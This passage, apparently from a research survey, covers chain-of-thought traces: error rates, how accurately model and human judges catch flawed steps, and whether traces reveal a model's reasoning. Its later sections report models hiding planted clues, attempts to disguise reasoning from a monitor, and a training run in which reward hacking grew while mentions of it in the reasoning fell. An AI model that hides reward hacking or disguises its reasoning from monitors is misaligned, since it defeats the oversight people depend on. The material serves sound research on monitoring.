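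They also object specifically to the test of inserting mistakes. The test assumes that the model needs its trace to answer correctly, but in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, traces improved accuracy only slightly on most tasks. A model that ignores a false line may be relying on the question instead, as a careful reader would. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning, and that none of their tests is conclusive on its own.

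Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. This comes closer to the model's internal processing, but they still describe it as a measure of consistency.

Arcuschin and colleagues accept the same limit for their reversed questions, and they also examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes, simple formulas applied to this activity, to predict how often the model would answer yes to a given type of question. The probes used only activity from when the model was processing the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. On question types left out of the training, the best probe explained about 67% of the variation. The leaning towards yes or no was therefore partly present before the first reasoning step, as post-hoc reasoning would require.

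The 67% is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of many probes at different layers and positions. It also shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the activity the probe reads and checking whether the answers change, but have not yet done so.

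## How well people and models find the errors

Arcuschin and colleagues could examine one model's internal activity, but most people who check a trace have only its text. How well they find its errors matters because most published error rates depend on judges who make mistakes, so a measured rate can be too high or too low. It also matters because a reader who can't tell a flawed step from a sound one gains little from seeing the steps.

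### Measures of a judge's accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that a judge flags. Specificity is the share of error-free traces that the judge passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

A judge that flags every trace has perfect sensitivity, and one that flags none has perfect specificity, but both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss. In the Durham study by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of the traces. It had the highest sensitivity of the eight models tested as judges, 97.2%, but its specificity was 7.8% and its balanced accuracy was 52.5%.

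Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when correct and incorrect traces aren't equally common. Dekoninck and colleagues tested model judges on 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct. A judge that called every proof incorrect would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

### Model judges of mathematical proofs

The best model judge in that test, GPT-5, came close to the level of people. It agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs, or 90.8% when it took a majority vote over five attempts. Two people who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. Human verdicts are sometimes wrong, however. If people misjudge 5% of proofs, as Dekoninck and colleagues estimate, and the mistakes are independent, GPT-5's true accuracy on a single attempt would be about 94%, compared with 95% for a person. The margin of error for GPT-5 is 3.5 percentage points,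 so the test can't show which is better.

Most of these proofs answered school-level contest problems. The researchers also tested several judges on 560 solutions to undergraduate problems from the Putnam:

| Judge | Mostly school-level contests | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 70.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 78.3% |

The two sets may contain different shares of correct proofs, which affects ordinary accuracy. Even so, a judge's score on one kind of problem is a poor guide to its score on another.

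Four models judged both their own proofs and those of other models, and all except Qwen3-235B were least accurate on their own. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by the other three models. Giving the judges a correct solution for comparison helped little, with changes in accuracy ranging from −2.7 to +4.7 points.

People also miss errors. When two human graders disagreed, usually one had overlooked a mistake, so clearer instructions would not have helped. Partway through the project, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving graders a list of possible problems in each proof, written by o4-mini, without its verdict on the proof. The graders said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. They did not agree with o4-mini's verdicts more often than before, which suggests the lists did not bias them much.

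Judging each step is harder than judging a whole proof. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on their 200 olympiad solutions. GPT-5 was best, with a balanced accuracy of 89.7% for whole solutions, 86.5% for individual steps and 70.6% for finding the first error. Weaker models often accepted wrong steps. Claude Sonnet 4's published scores imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps but caught only about 44% of the wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in roughly 1% of the flawed solutions.

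In one of the solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. The human annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, one of the stronger open-weight judges, accepted it without mentioning the generalisation.

A judge that does well on older problems may fail on these olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in solutions from the dataset by Zheng and colleagues, but 37.3 on the olympiad solutions. This score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so it is low if either accuracy is low.

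More reasoning per verdict helped the judges that Pandit and colleagues tested with it, but taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts by gpt-oss-20b did not help. Asking for a verdict on every step, instead of asking directly for the first error, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy at finding the first error from 52.5% to 66.1%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how subtle a strong model's mistakes are, rather than from a model checking its own work.

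Newer models still make mistakes when checking proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three sets of expert-graded proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted more flawed proofs and more often gave a different verdict when asked again. But the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded strict checking of each step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model then rejected many correct proofs.

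Naik and colleagues describe two ways gpt-oss-120b missed errors. In one proof, it repeated an invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, it made up the missing justification itself and did not report the gap. One of their new prompts makes use of this gap-filling by telling the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Accepting a proof only if at least eight of twelve verdicts from varied prompts were favourable raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one of the sets from 75.5% to 85.2%.

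Giving partial credit is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, for people as well as models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put errors into solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

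### Physics solutions with and without the answer

A judge that knows the right answer can find many flawed solutions without checking the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues measured this effect by having eight models read the same 237 physics solutions, 107 of which contain an error. The judges at first saw only the problem and the numbered steps:

| Judge | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
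|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0% | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |

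The researchers then gave the judges the correct final answer and warned them that a solution can reach it through a false step. Average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. Average sensitivity rose by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer, but it fell from about 52% to about 44% on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. That drop could be due to chance, though there was no sign of an improvement.

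A judge could reach the higher score by checking only final answers. A program that flagged every solution whose final answer differed from the key would catch all 83 wrong answers and raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 24 of the other flawed solutions. Its balanced accuracy would still be 88.8%, well above the judges' average with the key.

The judges were much worse at finding the exact step. On average, they named the first false step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions when they didn't have the key and 37.9% when they did. Unclear labels explain some of the low scores. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the labelling models and the final label all agreed on the step, the judges named it 38.2% of the time without the key and 63.2% with it. They also named a step after the first error more often when they had the key, as they would if they worked backwards from a wrong answer.

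When the answer key was wrong, the judges tended to accept flawed solutions that agreed with it and to report nonexistent errors in correct solutions that disagreed with it.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, also found that knowing the correct answer does little to help models check steps. They gave four smaller models the answer and had them look for faulty steps, and 11 of 12 comparisons showed no significant change.

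### Correcting a measured error rate

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true error rate from the share of traces it flags. Some flags are correct and the rest are false alarms, so

> flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

> true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

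*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for model judges and estimating sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample.

In the Durham study, 45.1% of the solutions contained an error. Claude Fable 5 flagged 35.0%, which is too low, and Qwen3-32B flagged 64.6%, which is too high. The formula corrects both:

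> Claude Fable 5: (0.350 + 0.961 − 1) ÷ (0.726 + 0.961 − 1) = 0.311 ÷ 0.687 = 45%
> Qwen3-32B: (0.646 + 0.380 − 1) ÷ (0.676 + 0.380 − 1) = 0.026 ÷ 0.056 = 46%

The two corrected rates look equally good only because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same solutions as the flag rates. On a new set of 237 solutions with the same true rate, the flag rate could easily differ by three percentage points by chance. That difference would move the estimate to 41% or 50% for Claude Fable 5, and to 100% or an impossible −7% for Qwen3-32B.

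The correction is unstable for Qwen3-32B because the model flagged 67.6% of the flawed solutions and 62.0% of the sound ones, so a flag is very weak evidence of an error. The correction divides by the difference between those two shares, 0.056, which turns an error of one point in the flag rate into an error of about 18 points in the result. For Claude Fable 5, the same error becomes about 1.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this case and calls the difference Youden's J. The labelled sample has only 107 flawed and 130 sound solutions, and Qwen3-32B's J is so small that its true value could be zero.

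The correction also assumes that the judge performs equally well on the new traces and the labelled ones. This was not true of the model panel that Ren and colleagues used to find shortcuts. The panel flagged a smaller share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers than of the clean solutions in the labelled sample, so the formula gives a negative rate of shortcuts.

The correction to a process-error rate should use the judge's sensitivity on right-answer traces only. Without the key, the eight Durham judges caught an average of 62% of all flawed solutions, but only about 52% of those with the right answer. Using 62% would make the corrected rate too low.

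A very low flag rate may mean that the judge is missing errors rather than that the traces contain few. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer-service style conversations that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure people had found. If a judge caught a fifth of faulty cases, raised no false alarms and flagged 10% of all cases, the true rate would be about 50%. If a judge flags nothing, its verdicts alone cannot set any limit on the true rate.

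### How many flags are right

A person who acts on a judge's flags needs to know how many of them point to a real error. This depends on how common errors are as well as on the judge. Take the 154 Durham solutions with a right answer, 24 flawed and 130 sound, and suppose that a judge catches half of the flawed ones and passes 90% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
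| Flawed | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Sound | 13 | 117 | 130 |
| Total | 25 | 129 | 154 |

Only 12 of the 25 flags are correct, but a flag still raises the chance of an error from 16% to 48%, while a pass lowers it only to 9%. The average Durham judge without the key did much worse, catching about half of the flawed solutions but passing only 65.5% of the sound ones. At those rates, about 45 of 57 flags would be false alarms.

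Only two of the 154 solutions contain load-bearing errors. If only those errors count, a judge that caught both and passed 90% of the other 152 solutions would wrongly flag about 15, so about one in nine of its flags would be right. Flags are more reliable where errors are common. If half of the correct answers had flawed reasoning, as Guo and colleagues found for contest problems, a judge that caught half of the flawed solutions and passed 90% of the rest would be right in 83% of its flags.

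### What human readers miss

In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks*, eight of nine experienced users said they sometimes or often read traces for mistakes. However, ordinary readers lack the instructions and time that the expert graders in the proof studies had.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step explanation, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had left some explanations sound and changed others. They removed an important step, made a step contradict an earlier one, or added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text. They also varied whether the verdict matched the one in the dataset. These are the shares of readers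 who reported an error:

| Explanation | All readers | Verdict matched | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers overlooked about 60% of the missing steps and about a third of the other flaws. A missing step leaves no false sentence to notice, and some readers may reasonably have thought the step too obvious to write down.

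Readers reported more errors of every kind when the verdict did not match, mostly because they were more suspicious rather than better at detecting errors. For contradictions, the gap between correct reports and false alarms was 51 percentage points with a matching verdict and 55 without one. For missing steps, it fell from 27 points to 21. Like the model judges with an answer key, the readers seem to have used the conclusion as evidence about the steps.

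Readers who missed a flaw rated their trust in the model at 3.12 out of 7 on average, almost the same as readers of sound explanations (3.23). Readers who noticed the flaw averaged 1.99. The experiment did not test whether noticing the flaw lowered their trust or distrust made them look harder. Average trust was below the midpoint of the scale even for sound explanations, so these readers were not generally credulous.

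Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors but did not make them trust the model more than neutral wording did. Readers reported an error 40.5% of the time when the wording was confident (for example, "it is evident that"), 47.0% when it was neutral, and 50.4% when it was cautious. Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording and 2.56 for cautious wording. These error-reporting rates appear to include responses to sound explanations, because their average is far below the rate for flawed ones. Part of the drop with confident wording may therefore be due to fewer false alarms.

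Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that can read images. They also had the most trouble with missing steps, catching 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate test, defining the three kinds of flaw in the prompt raised the share of missing steps caught from 31% to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20%. Telling the model to look specifically for missing premises raised that share to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

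The researchers also looked for flaws that arise naturally when models explain moral judgments about images. Using GPT-5.2 as the judge, they report that missing steps were the most common flaw and accounted for 56% to 68% of the explanations from six models. But in a smaller check on 50 scenarios, the same judge found flaws in only 23.0% of GPT-5.2's own explanations. The two results are compatible only if the higher figures are shares of the flawed explanations. The 23.0% also can't be an exact count, because 23% of 50 is 11.5.

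The 23.0% is barely above the 20% of sound explanations that the judge flagged in the test of instructions. If the judge was as accurate here as in that test, where it caught 79% to 99% of flawed explanations depending on the type of flaw, the correction formula gives a true rate of about 4% or 5%. Because the 20% comes from only 50 explanations, the true rate could also be as low as zero or as high as about 20%.

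## What flawed reasoning can still reveal about a model

Whether an error in a trace reveals anything about the model depends on how the trace relates to the process that produced the answer. Some researchers think a trace lets us observe that process, while others think its resemblance to reasoning may be an accident.

### The window argument

The case for reading a trace as a window has four premises:

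1. The text comes before the answer, so the model has not already settled on an answer when it starts to write.
2. The answer depends on the text, so different steps would have led to a different answer.
3. The words influence what the model writes next roughly as their ordinary meaning would lead a reader to expect.
4. The text leaves out nothing that decided the answer.

A model can lean towards an answer before it writes the first word of its trace, as the probes of Llama 3.3 70B suggested. Errors are evidence of such a leaning when they all favour the same answer, like the page counts that changed with the wording of the question. A random arithmetic slip is not evidence of one, because it would rarely produce an answer chosen in advance.

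In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 16 cm, then adds 13 without comment and reaches the right answer, 30. Anyone who followed the text would get 33. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written result, so this error counts against the premise that the answer depends on the text. If the model had answered 33, the same error would have supported that premise. It would also have supported the premise about meaning, because the model would have treated the 16 as a length and added it to the others. An error in an attempt that the model abandons is weak evidence either way.

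Errors in a trace have little bearing on whether it leaves something out. A model can write out every step of a mistaken calculation, and it can also use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it anywhere in a flawless derivation.

### Incomplete explanations

Barez and colleagues reject the window argument mainly because they think traces leave out too much and often have too little influence on the answer. They examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 also treated the chain as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and in work on autonomous systems (17 of 27). They imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but misclassifies them as a static sign. If the trace reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers will look for the fault in the wrong place.

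Much of the evidence that models' explanations omit what influenced their answers comes from experiments that plant patterns or answers in the prompt. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions where it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. In a later test with an answer planted in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

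Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect such gaps, which is that a transformer does many computations in parallel, while a trace presents one sequence of steps. To work out 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the result, recognise it from the eight times table and calculate it. A written long division would describe at most one of these methods, so it would be incomplete even if it were accurate.

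But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. A hint that the trace never mentions can still affect the answer through the trace, by changing the steps that the model writes and then uses. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) points out that Turpin and colleagues ruled out only the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer through the trace alone. It also argues that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and convey less.

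Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what such numbers add up to. When researchers asked afterwards how it had done the sum, it described the usual method of adding digits and carrying, but that description was not a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues write that silent corrections, like the one in the triangle problem, appear frequently in mathematics, but the published paper they cite, by Arcuschin and colleagues, found few candidates and reports the search as a negative result.

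Barez and colleagues advise people to keep using chains of thought but to confirm them by other means, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. They also accept that a flawed chain of thought "might actually reflect the model's strategy", in which case the flaw is informative.

### Text that helps without being true

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) go further and dispute the premise about meaning. They agree that writing text before the answer helps the model, but they think the text may resemble human reasoning only by accident and that users should not judge an answer by it.

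Their main evidence comes from small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the A* search algorithm had explored it, and the path A* found. A* follows fixed rules, so a program can check the records that a trained model writes. Whether a model's record was valid was only loosely related to whether its path was correct.

The researchers then paired each maze and its correct path with the record for a different maze. Models trained only on these swapped records found correct paths about as often as models trained on matching records, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two. Reinforcement learning improved the paths further, but the validity of the records stayed very low. In a separate question-answering experiment, Llama and Qwen models did better after training on incorrect traces with correct answers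 than after training on correct traces.

If a false chain of thought helps a model as much as a true one, its truth can't be what makes it useful. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text works as an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not people can interpret it. On this view, a reader learns nothing about how the model reached its answer by finding that a step is true or false.

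The maze results show that a model can learn to use text in this way, but not that a large model trained on human language does so. Training on swapped records gave the maze models no reason to use the records' content. In the yogurt and button problems, however, ordinary language models calculated with the altered numbers from inserted mistakes and reached wrong answers that followed from them. These answers are hard to explain unless the models used the numbers as numbers. Many other inserted mistakes didn't change the answer, though, so this evidence applies only to steps that the answer depends on.

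Kambhampati and colleagues also object to reading "aha" as a sudden insight, because that word is the only difference between the model's input on one run and the next. This is a fair caution about what the word means, but one word can still have a large effect. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, adding "Wait" helped models recover after being given the start of an unrelated trace.

### Reasoning that the task requires

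*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, calls it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to internal computation. Korbak and colleagues take the opposite view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They accept that traces are imperfect and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but consider traces valuable for oversight alongside other methods. If a model needs its trace as working memory for a hard task, part of its reasoning has to appear where people can read it.

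They also ask developers to keep traces readable. Kambhampati and colleagues find this ironic, since the request implies that traces may not stay interpretable on their own. But traces can be useful evidence now even if they could easily stop being interpretable later.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separate traces that rationalise an answer from traces that the model needs to do the task. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, sums up their finding as traces being more faithful when the task requires them. In one experiment, a model had to solve a hard science question while disguising its reasoning as work in a different subject. Without help, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could fool a second model monitoring the reasoning.

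METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports a larger test. METR gave three reasoning models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, and added a clue to the answer of each problem. A right answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. When a model could not use a clue without writing out steps, its reasoning showed the main steps or mentioned the clue, with three possible exceptions in 21,272 traces.

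An invented example from the same work shows how a false trace can still be informative. A model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its trace, the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. METR calls such a trace unfaithful in a strict sense, because it hides the clue behind a made-up dream, and faithful in a relaxed sense, because it contains the steps of the calculation.

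METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the final output, and had it judge whether the model that produced the trace had used a clue. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the traces that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. If only 10 traces in 10,000 used a clue, a detector with these rates would catch nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 380 others.

Some earlier tests probably made traces look less faithful than they are. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same multiple-choice questions twice without hints, the model missed 52 the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. A switch to the right answer after a hint therefore does not prove that the hint caused the switch.

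The clues were artificial, and the prompts pushed the models to use them. METR expects traces to reveal much less about simple behaviour that needs no written steps, such as letting a protected characteristic influence the score for a job application. It also used only prompts to make models disguise their reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about models trained to do so.

These findings suggest that an error is more informative when the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve the problem, because the error is then more likely to be a mistake in the reasoning that produced the answer. If the model could have answered at once, a false step may belong to a justification that it never used.

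### Discounting an answer and certifying one

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for confirming a correct one. A visible flaw is a reason to doubt the answer, but a trace may also leave out something crucial and show no flaw. They expect the problem to grow when a system generates thousands of solutions and keeps the best, because it can end up choosing polished but incorrect reasoning.

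The Durham physics solutions allow a rough test of this rule. About 65% of all solutions had the right answer, compared with 22% of those with an error. An error was therefore a strong reason to discount the answer, and a load-bearing error was a much stronger one. Only two solutions with a load-bearing error had the right answer. If every wrong answer came from a load-bearing error, solutions with such an error were right about 2% of the time.

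An error in a long raw trace is almost useless as a warning that the answer is wrong. The judge in the study by Lee and colleagues marked an average of 17 wrong steps per trace when QwQ-32B answered hard science questions, and most of those steps were unconnected to the answer. When nearly every trace contains errors, they appear with both right and wrong answers. A reader therefore needs to check whether the answer used the false step before discounting the trace or its answer.

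The warning about certifying answers is too strong in one respect, because a proof that a reader has checked completely does establish its conclusion, even if it doesn't show what happened inside the model. As one would expect, all 130 Durham solutions without an error had the right answer. But it is hard to know that a trace has no errors. Claude Fable 5 was the best judge in the Durham test, and about one in five of the solutions it passed contained an error. Outside mathematics, a trace may also rest on recalled facts that rereading can't confirm.

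People nevertheless tend to treat a trace as proof that the answer is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment with users who could not check the answers themselves. Users who saw a trace or a summary of it trusted the answer more, whether or not it was right, so they accepted more wrong answers than users who saw only the answer.

### What a mistake can predict

A false step may come from a false fact the model learned, or from a method it never learned properly. It may also come from a misread question, as when a model reads a height of R as 2R and then reasons correctly from there. Clearer wording should remove that kind of error, but would not supply a missing fact or skill. Other false steps are slips that would disappear if the model tried again.

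We can say a model believes a false claim if its answers fit the claim whenever the claim matters. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a measure from earlier work, counterfactual simulatability, which tests how well an explanation of one answer lets a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. Readers can apply this test without deciding whether a trace is really thought.

The cosine problem shows how precise such a prediction could be. Qwen2-7B-Instruct went wrong there by using the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). If the model generally relies on that rule, its answers to two new questions, again with n between 0 and 180, should be:

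| Question | Expected working | Expected answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos n° = cos 560° | 560 − 360 = 200, then 180 − 200 = −20 | 20 | 160 |
| cos n° = cos 400° | 400 − 360 = 40 | 40 | 40 |

The second question doesn't require the rule, so the model should get it right. Someone who knew only that the model was weak at trigonometry could not predict this pattern. Zheng and colleagues did not ask these follow-up questions, so the false rule could also have been a slip.

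In the logic problems by Rao and colleagues, a reader who had seen Claude Sonnet 4 reason correctly to True and then answer False on the first set could have predicted the form of every mistake on the second. The traces showed what the model would answer when it made a mistake, but not which problems it would get wrong.

In the film question from Arcuschin and colleagues, a date in the model's reasoning was a poor predictor of its other answers. One of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990, before *Taal*. If that were a stable belief, the model should have answered no when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*, but it nearly always answered yes. The small models that Hu and colleagues tested also often got a fact wrong in their reasoning but right when asked about it separately.

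Running a model on the same problem again is an easy way to check whether an error was a random slip. When Arcuschin and colleagues reran the problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken an illogical shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% of its correct answers overall. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 65% includes solutions with wrong answers, but random slips would rarely recur so often. The test reused the same problems, so it doesn't show that the flaw would carry over to new ones.

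Training may make traces better predictors. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Hase and Potts that trains models on pairs of reversed questions. The method raised monitoring accuracy by 35 percentage points.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make a trace less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

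The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

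Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen open discussion of shortcuts fall by 61% and might have concluded that the model was taking fewer of them. But if the run began with, say, 100 hacks and the 26% measures the growth in their number, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. Mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, so most of the 61% drop would have come from the model writing less about each hack it mentioned.

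In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was hidden from the training process. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% increase in signs of hacking, which might have happened anyway.

OpenAI had already studied this risk deliberately in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), where GPT-4o read the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini to catch reward hacking. This can work far better than checking only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to the training reward helped as long as the optimisation pressure was light. But models can also learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continue to reward hack, as Barez and colleagues note in their summary of this research. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

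Penalizing false steps in raw traces could have a similar effect. A model might stop writing down doubtful guesses without relying on them any less, so the process-error rate would fall even though the process was no sounder. Steps that the model needs to write to reach the answer should be harder to suppress, because it would get fewer answers right without them.
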